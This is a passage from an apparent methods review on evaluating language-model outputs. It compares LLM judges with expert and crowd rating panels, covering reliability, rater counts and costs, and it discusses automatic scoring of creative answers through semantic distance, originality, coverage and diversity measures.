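
Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored all 1,600 summaries with one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, using G-Eval's probability-weighted scoring, and compared the scores with each panel's ratings separately. The table shows the Pearson correlations between the judge's scores and each panel's average ratings, along with two comparisons between people.

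| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This judge would seem fairly good to a researcher who had only the experts' ratings and useless to one who had only the crowd's. The judge's weakness can't explain the gap, because the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. Narayanan also tried five smaller models from the same family. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while no model's correlation with the crowd exceeded 0.073 on any quality.

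Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random either. Their overall ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the experts', which suggests that they weren't simply giving each summary a single overall impression instead of separating the four qualities, since that impression should have resembled the experts' overall ratings.

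### Why a reliable panel can measure the wrong thing

The reliability of a panel is the expected correlation between its average ratings and those of a second panel of the same kind and size. It shows how much of the variation in the ratings would recur with new raters, but not what the raters are responding to. If five people scored lists of prerequisites by how familiar the words looked, their ratings could be highly reliable and still be unrelated to what a student needs to know.

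Researchers often correct a metric's correlation for noise in the human ratings by dividing it by the square root of the panel's reliability. For coherence, the crowd's reliability was 0.83, so the correction raises the judge's correlation only from 0.030 to 0.030 / √0.83 = 0.033. The high reliability also makes the crowd look like a sound standard.

Narayanan therefore also measured how much of the variation in the ratings is due to the system that wrote the summary. With the same number of summaries from each system, this share is

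η² = variance of the systems' average ratings / variance of all ratings

Suppose two systems write two summaries each. If a panel gives the first system 4 and 5 and the second 1 and 2, the averages are 4.5 and 1.5, and η² is 2.25 / 2.5 = 0.9. If another panel gives the first system 1 and 5 and the second 2 and 4, both averages are 3 and η² is 0. Even if the raters within each panel agree perfectly, only the first panel rates one system higher than the other on average.

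| Quality | Reliability, experts | Reliability, crowd | Share due to system, experts | Share due to system, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.300 | 0.006 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.339 | 0.010 |
| Fluency | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.242 | 0.012 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.179 | 0.012 |

SummEval has 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, so random ratings would give a share of about 15 / 1,599 = 0.009. The crowd's ratings separate the systems no better than random ratings would, although the crowd was the more reliable panel on relevance and coherence. A low share is a warning sign only if the systems differ in quality. Raters who simply preferred long summaries would produce a high share, because some systems write longer summaries than others, so a high share doesn't prove that a panel is right.

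It is still unclear what the crowdworkers agreed on. The source article explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in their ratings, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance, and summary length explained almost none. An error in the data could produce the same pattern. If the file attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, the five ratings in each set would still agree with each other but would be unrelated to the summary's author or quality. Narayanan checked that the copy of the data reproduces the published agreement within each panel, but that wouldn't detect this kind of error. SummEval also reported almost no correlation between the panels in 2021, so any such error would have to date from then or earlier.

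The comparison is also limited to one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. Only the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores, so the gap may come from the procedure rather than from expertise. The comparison is difficult to repeat on other data because few datasets keep the ratings of two separate panels for the same answers. Of the 13 datasets that Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed the full comparison on single answers.

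### Judges don't always side with experts

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found a small difference in the opposite direction. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts made each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Three LLM judges agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. Agreement with one panel therefore can't substitute for agreement with the other, and a judge can't be assumed to resemble the experts.

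The two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons, so the expert verdict often depended on the tie-breaking rule. The two panels named opposite winners in 2.5 to 29.8 percent of all comparisons, depending on the rule. Jha avoided the problem by looking only at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. These are probably the easier ones, but the panels still named opposite winners in 9.2 percent of them.

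Even so, both panels ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns against relying on this agreement, because the models' win rates were fairly far apart. Switching panels typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points. If ten models covered the same range of win rates, shifts of this size would change the order of at least two of them 86 percent of the time.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text labeling, found that language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

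### Judges that repeat their own scores

Some researchers check an LLM judge by running it several times on the same answers. The scores can be consistent and still be wrong, just as a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small LLM judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

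| Judge | Same score all three times | Pearson correlation with people | Average score compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23 points higher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 10 points higher |

The more repeatable judge agreed less with people. On mathematics, the correlation between Llama's scores and the human ratings was only 0.03. Both judges are old, and all the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, so these correlations are weak evidence about current judges. The human ratings are also unusual because the nine raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, far higher than in the other panels in this section. Tiwari doesn't say who the raters were.

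Repeating an identical prompt is an easy test of a judge's consistency. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the three judges reversed their preference in 24 to 45 percent of the comparisons. Only 47 percent of one judge's verdicts stayed the same when nothing but the required verdict format changed.

Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, tested whether four kinds of extra information improved the social-media posts written by their company's system, and compared a repeatable judge's scores with those of human reviewers. The judge scored each output three times, and its scores for a given quality stayed within one point of each other at least 97 percent of the time. Two people reviewed the outputs for 24 of the 96 tasks, and a third settled their larger disagreements. The table shows the average change in score on a five-point scale.

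| Information added | LLM judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task and audience | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Profile of the brand | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Style of earlier successful posts | −0.06 | +0.24 |
| Original context, when revising a post | +0.29 | +0.19 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on the direction of only one change out of four, but the human results are too weak a standard to establish whether the judge's scores are valid, however steady those scores are. The first two reviewers' agreement was no better than chance, with a kappa of 0 for both qualities of the original posts, and the confidence intervals for all four human results include zero.

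### When more than one rating is reasonable

Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a student needs data structures before starting machine learning, so low agreement doesn't always mean that the raters were careless. Suppose two experts rate the concept 1 out of 5 and two rate it 5. The average is 3, the same as if all four had found it moderately useful. A judge that answers 3 would match the panel's average while giving a rating that none of the experts chose.

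Disagreement among people can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose two people give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question. They never agree with each other, but a judge that flips a coin will match one of them every time, so its average agreement with them is 50 percent. Elangovan and colleagues found a milder version in real data. Five people and Claude 3 Sonnet decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares Krippendorff's alpha among the people with the alpha between Claude and the people's majority answer.

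| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge scored 0.83 on the items where people were unanimous, so it made mistakes even when the right answer was clear to everyone. Over all the items it seems as good as a person, but its apparent lead came from the items on which people were split. Part of this pattern is automatic, because sorting items by agreement guarantees that people score 1.00 in one group and close to 0 in another. The judge's score on the unanimous items is more useful because disagreement among people can't explain its errors there.

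Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low agreement, and comparing the whole spread of ratings, not just the averages. On SummEval's coherence ratings, comparing the spread showed that another judge, Mistral Large, never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for 24 percent of the summaries.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace some of the disagreement to the form of the question. A rater who considers both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one. If such raters tend to pick "yes" and the judge tends to pick "no", they will appear to disagree even though both would accept either answer. The remedy is to let raters choose every answer they consider reasonable, or to add an option such as "maybe" with a clear rule for when to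 use it.

The form of the question put to raters can determine which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues used existing ratings of online comments, in which one group of raters had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" but had not been asked whether "toxic" would also be reasonable. If none of them would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people on 61 percent of the comments and Mistral Small on 6 percent. If 30 percent of them would have accepted it, the figures are 55 percent for Claude and 84 percent for Mistral. The existing ratings don't show which assumption is right.

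### How many ratings each answer needs

If raters make independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings from r, the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For example, *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.53 for a single expert rating counseling sessions. For four experts, the formula gives 4 × 0.53 / (1 + 3 × 0.53) = 0.82, matching the reported figure. The next table shows the formula solved for the number of raters.

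| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 |

Real tasks cover much of this range. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of meaning, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with it. *PainterBench* (2026) collected 12 creativity ratings for each drawing. But more raters only reduce noise. Ratings from fifty of SummEval's crowdworkers would have a reliability of about 0.98 on coherence and would presumably still disagree with the experts' ratings.

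The usual three to five ratings per answer may be enough to compare a metric's scores with human ratings over hundreds of answers, but not to compare two single answers. In *SHOE* (2026), five people rated the similarity of each of 500 pairs from 0 to 4. The standard error of each average was 0.34, so two pairs' averages would have to differ by nearly a full point for the difference to be clearly more than noise.

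Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, asked how many ratings it takes to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. They resampled real ratings to simulate the two models, then randomly altered 30 percent of the worse model's responses. The best number of ratings per item depended on the data and on how they combined the ratings:

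- For majority votes on whether online comments were toxic, one rating per comment worked best, with 2,500 ratings in total.
- For majority votes on the safety of chatbot conversations, the best design had 40 ratings per conversation and 5,000 in total.
- When they compared the full spread of safety ratings instead, 1,000 ratings were enough, with 100 for each conversation.

The last design covers only ten conversations, which is too few to represent the questions people ask a chatbot. The simulation also didn't try more than 100 ratings per item, so the best number could be higher. People disagree more about safety and toxicity than they would about most lists of prerequisites, so such lists may need fewer ratings.

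The simulations also showed that it matters who gave each rating. One harsh rater who scores many answers affects all of them, so the ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ratings would. When Pandita and colleagues ignored this, the best number of ratings in the last design appeared to be 40 instead of 100.

Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice between LLM judges more than any other change they tested. With a single rating, the decision on an item differed from the whole rater population's decision 30 percent of the time. One rating per item on a question that covered every possible view worked as well as three on a question that didn't, so rewriting the question can reduce the number of ratings needed by two thirds.

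### What ratings cost

SummEval's crowdworkers earned an average of $12 an hour. The educators in the odd-one-out study by Nam and colleagues earned $50, or roughly $2.30 to $3.90 per choice. LLM judges cost far less. Zhao and colleagues paid about 27 yuan (less than US$4) for 1,440 judgments, which typically took about eight seconds each.

Collecting four ratings for each of 200 lists of prerequisites, at five minutes per rating, would take 67 hours. This would cost about $3,300 with experts at $50 an hour, or $800 with crowdworkers at $12. Fourteen experts per list would cost about $11,700. A pilot in which both panels rate the same few dozen lists would show whether the crowdworkers' ratings are close enough to the experts' to justify the saving.

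## Scoring creative answers

Similarity scores are high for an old idea in new words and low for a new idea, because a new idea resembles nothing on the reference list. Suppose the question is "What can you do with a brick?" and the reference list is building a wall, holding a door open and weighing down a tarpaulin. The table shows three answers with invented similarity scores.

| Answer | Type of answer | Similarity to the closest reference idea | Distance (1 − similarity) |
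|---|---|---|---|
| Use it as a doorstop | New wording of a listed idea | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Grind it into red pigment for paint | Good idea, not listed | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Renew a passport | Irrelevant | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The third column shows what each answer would contribute to best-match precision. The doorstop gets most of the credit, and the pigment gets no more than the passport. Rescaling the scores or setting a threshold can't fix this, because any rule based only on the closest similarity must treat the pigment and the passport alike.

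Creativity researchers often use embedding similarity in reverse, scoring an answer as more original the further it is from known ideas. If the task is to name uses for a brick, grinding it into pigment then scores higher than using it as a doorstop, as it should, but so does using it as a passport, which makes no sense.

### Distance from known ideas as originality

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, used such a score to compare ways of getting language models to find creative solutions. One task was to control traffic on a one-lane bridge. The researchers wrote down three conventional solutions: switching direction on a timer, switching when the queue is empty, and letting a fixed number of cars cross before switching. They then scored the novelty of each new solution in three steps:

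1. A language model reduces the solution to its core idea, then to a single phrase that describes how it works.
2. A program embeds the phrase and finds its highest cosine similarity to any known solution.
3. The program subtracts this similarity from 1 and divides the result by the largest distance between a known solution and a reference solution that the researchers consider optimal.

As a formula,

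novelty = (1 − highest similarity to a known solution) / (largest distance from a known solution to the optimal one)

If the highest similarity is 0.70 and the largest distance is 0.40, novelty is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The division makes the scale easier to read but doesn't change the order of a task's solutions. An irrelevant answer can still score above 1, since it may be further from the known solutions than the optimal one is.

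The score depends heavily on the list of known solutions, which had only three or four entries per task. Posting a worker with a stop sign at each end is a familiar way to run a one-lane road, but it isn't on the list, so it might count as novel. Gaps in the list lower the scores of good answers when the scoring rewards similarity, and inflate the scores of familiar answers when it rewards distance.

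Ten PhD students also rated the solutions. The table shows the Pearson correlations between their ratings and the automatic scores. A language model assigned the utility score, which measures how well a solution works. The creativity score is the average of the novelty and utility scores.

| Score | 27 averages (9 methods on 3 tasks) | 267 single solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.17 |
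| Utility | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Creativity | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani cite the 0.71 correlation as support for automatic scoring. The correlation for novelty alone was weak, and it was not statistically significant for the 27 averages, so the 0.71 doesn't show that distance measures novelty. The combined score can match people's ratings more closely than either part does, for example if the language model's utility ratings partly reflect what people consider novel.

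### Why distance needs a separate test of usefulness

A program can get a high semantic distance score without being creative. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and the score is based on the average distance between their embeddings. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. A simple algorithm that chose words by their embedding distances scored 94.1.

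A newer version of the task adds a cue word, such as "rock", and requires every noun to be related to it. Each answer gets two scores, the average distance between the nouns and their average similarity to the cue. The cue requirement rules out random words, but the similarity score favors obvious associations. "Stone" would probably score higher than "concert", although "concert" is more inventive.

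In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for unusual uses of everyday objects while it played different characters. As a control, they replaced the content words in some character descriptions with made-up ones, and the model began to suggest uses such as "shield from nasnorn rain". Made-up words have embeddings far from those of ordinary phrases, so they raised every distance score without making the ideas more original. The researchers deleted these words before scoring.

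They also had an LLM judge remove invalid uses from all the answers, then measured how far each remaining use was from the closest entry on a list of common uses. They scored usefulness separately. Combining their most varied characters with a prompt meant to encourage creativity raised average originality from 10.8 to 17.7 but lowered usefulness from 4.30 to 3.38 on a five-point scale. Nearly 98 percent of the uses were still valid, so checking only validity would have missed most of this drop.

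Averaging novelty and utility weakens the protection against answers that are original but useless. Under the *Universe of Thoughts* formula, an answer with a novelty of 1 and a utility of 0 gets 0.5 for creativity, which is higher than the 0.41 that one of the real methods averaged on a task about electricity prices. It is safer to reject useless answers first and then measure the originality of the rest.

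### How well automatic scores match people on unusual uses

The best-studied test of this kind is the Alternate Uses Task, in which people name as many unusual uses as they can for an object such as a shoe or a fork. Researchers have scored its answers with embeddings, with models trained on human ratings and with general LLM judges.

Moon and colleagues compared their LLM judge, Qwen3.6-27B, with two human raters on 139 valid uses from an older study. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

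| Quality | Judge and first rater | Judge and second rater | The two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Usefulness | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The judge did about equally well on originality, usefulness and surprise, but the people agreed with each other much less on originality. The judge therefore came closest to replacing a person on that quality.

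A larger study found much weaker agreement. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, used 4,813 Italian answers from 81 psychology students and from 81 separate chats with GPT-4o. Two trained students had rated the originality of every answer. The researchers compared these ratings with those of three automatic scorers:

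- OCSAI, a version of GPT-3 trained on 27,217 rated answers to the task.
- CLAUS, a smaller language model trained on 136,621 rated answers in 12 languages.
- GPT-4o, with the same instructions as the human raters.

OCSAI's scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings overall (0.28), but more strongly for the students' answers alone (0.59). The overall correlation was low partly because 94 percent of the human ratings were a 2 on the five-point scale, which left little variation to predict, especially among GPT-4o's answers.

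The result also looks poor next to OCSAI's earlier results. Domanti and colleagues cite older studies in which OCSAI's correlation with human ratings reached 0.81, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance. In these studies, semantic distance usually means one minus the cosine similarity between the object and the proposed use. For "shovel" and "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase", the distance is 0.63. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) describes how some versions give important words more weight, so that "doorstop" counts for more than "it".

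Semantic distance tracked human ratings better when researchers averaged the scores of all of a person's answers. Averaging also lets a metric rank language models well even when it misjudges single answers. The test may also be a weak measure of creativity outside the laboratory. Schapiro and colleagues cite reviews in which people's scores on it correlated at only 0.17 to 0.22 with their self-reported creative achievements.

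### Longer answers look more original

All three automatic scorers in the study by Domanti and colleagues gave GPT-4o's answers higher scores than the students' answers. Human raters placed GPT-4o between the less creative and the more creative half of the students. GPT-4o's answers were more elaborate, so the researchers reduced every answer to its core idea and rescored it. In an example they give from earlier work, instructions for filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake become "Portable Zen Garden". The table shows average originality on a five-point scale.

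| Scorer | Text scored | GPT-4o | Less creative students | More creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Full answer | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

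When only the core ideas were rated, the more creative half of the students scored higher than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's rating of its own answers dropped by 1.43 points. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for machine answers reversed. The reversal is clear when GPT-4o is the scorer but less clear with OCSAI and CLAUS. Each scorer's own ratings determined which students counted as more creative, which gives that half an advantage. If the two halves gave similar numbers of answers, OCSAI's average for all students was about 2.63, still below GPT-4o's 2.77, and CLAUS rated students and GPT-4o almost equally.

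The human raters did not score the core ideas separately, so the experiment can't show whether shortening the answers improves agreement with people. It does show that elaboration can change which group scores higher. Some of the earlier comparisons of people and language models listed in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) used OCSAI ratings, so longer answers may have helped the models there too.

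The problem is worse for stories. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. Readers rated the two groups similarly for creativity, with scores of 3.16 out of 5 for the stories by people and 3.27 for those by models. An LLM judge gave every machine-written story a 5 for both creativity and originality, so those scores can't be used to rank them. On the stories by people, the judge's Kendall correlation with the readers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. An embedding measure of how much a story's sentences differ in meaning had a weak negative correlation with rated creativity, perhaps because readers dislike stories that jump between topics.

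### The consensual assessment technique

The raters in the study by Domanti and colleagues had learned to look for three things: how uncommon an idea is, how far it is from ordinary thinking and how clever it is. The consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in the early 1980s, takes the opposite approach. Experts in the field rate each work by their own sense of what is creative, without a definition or a list of criteria. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, describe its main rules:

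- The experts work independently.
- They don't know who made the work.
- Nobody gives them criteria.
- They use a numerical scale with at least three levels.

Expert panels average about ten members but range from two to forty. If the ratings reach a reliability of about 0.7, their average becomes the work's creativity score. The rationale is that experts who agree without instructions must be responding to something they all recognize, though this may be a shared fashion rather than lasting quality. An LLM judge of the G-Eval kind works differently, since its prompt defines the quality being scored and lists the steps for assessing it.

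In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the technique on 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. They averaged the ratings of three trained evaluators, a small panel by the usual standard, and compared these averages with ratings from six language models. The Pearson correlations ranged from 0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. Averaging the six models' ratings gave a correlation of 0.50, no better than the best single model. Averaging should have helped if the models' errors were independent, so the models probably misjudge many of the same ideas.

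Lyu and colleagues looked for the reason in which standards each model rated as important. Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. On average, the models rated 17 as important, including all those related to novelty but only some related to usefulness. They mostly rated the social and commercial context, such as a product's brand or how fashionable it is, as unimportant. The models that rated more of the standards as important also agreed better with the evaluators, but with only six models, other differences between them could explain this.

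In another experiment with 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, information about context changed people's creativity ratings but hardly affected the models'. It is debatable whether this is a fault in the models, since a famous brand may make people rate a product as more creative without making the idea any better.

### Do judges match people better on originality or on quality?

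Whether originality or usefulness is easier to score seems to depend on the task. For short answers suggesting uses for everyday objects, the judge tested by Moon and colleagues came closer to the human level on originality than on usefulness. *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025) found that raters of software projects agreed more on usefulness than on novelty. Raters may be able to judge a project's usefulness from its description alone, but they need to know what else exists to judge its novelty.

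*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that LLM judges comparing research proposals chose the same winner as human annotators 77 percent of the time for likely impact and 72 percent for originality. Each figure is based on about 60 comparisons, so chance could easily explain the difference between them. The two figures also come from different judges.

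Sawicki and colleagues had language models rank 90 poems, 30 each from the magazine *Poetry*, smaller magazines and a beginners' web forum. When the models saw 15 poems at a time, the Spearman correlation between their rankings and the level of publication was 0.77 to 0.87 for quality and 0.67 to 0.75 for innovativeness. In an earlier study, non-experts' quality rankings of the same poems had a correlation of −0.33 with the level of publication.

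This is weak evidence that judges assess quality better than innovativeness, because a magazine's prestige is mainly a measure of quality. A judge that correctly rated a beginner's poem as innovative would be marked wrong. The models may also have seen the published poems in training. When Claude 3 Opus ranked all 90 poems at once, it scored higher on innovativeness (0.63 to 0.68) than on quality (0.57). A proper test would have an expert panel rate the same works separately for originality and quality. Lyu and colleagues collected only an overall creativity rating, so their study can't settle the question either.

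LLM judges of creativity can also be unstable. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a judge gave consistent results across three runs only 40 percent of the time. Adding examples to the prompt may help. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), this raised two small models' correlations with the reference originality scores from 0.60–0.67 to 0.74–0.76.

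### Adding references and accepted answers

Collecting reference lists from several people can reduce the conflict between similarity and novelty. If a second person lists pigment as a use for a brick, that answer no longer looks irrelevant. Some conflict remains, because the most original answers are those that nobody listed. Adding references also raises the scores of irrelevant answers, as *RECOM* showed with closest-reply scores on Reddit questions.

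The evidence that references help in scoring creative work is mostly indirect. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short Persian literary texts, cites a 2025 study in which comparison with a reference improved agreement with people. In *RAVEL*, removing the reference text sharply lowered an LLM judge's agreement with expert annotators. Neither result shows how much additional references would help.

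Another remedy is to add good answers from the models to the list. The researcher collects every answer that matches nothing on the list and shows it to a panel without naming the model that wrote it. The researcher then adds the answers the panel accepts to the list, and a program scores all the models again. Suppose a model suggests the doorstop, the pigment and the passport. One of its three answers is correct under the original list, and the count rises to two after the panel accepts the pigment.

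In the *NORA* study of first-person videos, correcting for missing actions and unrecognized paraphrases raised scores only modestly. Creative questions have more good answers that nobody listed, so the correction could well be larger for them.

Enlarging the list lowers recall, because no model can be expected to name forty uses for a brick. It is therefore better to measure recall against the original list and use the longer list only to decide which answers are acceptable. The longer list also favors the models whose answers went to the panel, so the unmatched answers of any model added later need the same check.

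An originality score needs a separate list of ideas that were known before the test, and this list should stay fixed, as it did in *Universe of Thoughts*. If the pigment were added to the list, its distance from the known ideas would drop to 0, and the model that proposed it would lose its credit. The researcher can also count how many other models gave the same accepted answer, since rarity is a sign of originality that doesn't depend on embeddings.

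### Separate scores for coverage, validity and originality

Coverage is the share of the original reference ideas that a model names. Validity is the share of its own ideas that a panel or judge accepts. Originality is the average distance of the accepted ideas from the known ones. The table shows scores for three answers to the brick question. The reference list also serves as the list of known ideas. The distances are assumed to be 0.15 for each paraphrase and 0.70 for every other idea.

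| Answer | Coverage | Validity | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop, garden wall, weight for a tarpaulin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Doorstop, red pigment, bed warmer | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Doorstop, renew a passport, learn Portuguese | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Best-match precision would rank the first answer highest and tie the other two. Distance alone would also tie the second and third, at 0.52. The separate scores show that the first answer is complete but conventional, the second is inventive and the third is mostly irrelevant. A teacher who wants a dependable list of prerequisites needs the first answer's coverage, while a designer looking for new products may care more about the second's originality.

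When a model answers the same question many times, evaluators also need to score how varied its answers are. Schapiro and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task but used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. None of the distance tests they studied significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended prompts were.

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measured variety with semantic entropy. At each step of a solution, they sampled ten possible continuations and grouped those with the same meaning. If the groups have the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

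semantic entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + … + pₙ × ln pₙ)

Semantic entropy measures the range of ideas in a set of answers by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Ten rewordings of one idea form a single group and score 0, while five equally likely ideas score ln 5 = 1.61. On 50 practical problems, people compared three language models and chose the one with the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with their choices with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for cosine similarity and 0.34 to 0.37 for measures based on shared words. Unrelated nonsense would also form many groups, so a panel of LLM judges separately checked whether the solutions worked.

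Quality, novelty and diversity scores each need their own check against human ratings. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports all three for answers to creative prompts. Its five LLM judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty but only 0.39 for diversity, and these figures measure how well the judges agreed with each other, not with human raters. *CreativityPrism* (2025) reports the same three scores, but it tested its judges against human annotators and kept only tasks on which the annotators agreed at least moderately. This makes the remaining scores more trustworthy but excludes the tasks on which people disagree most about what is creative.
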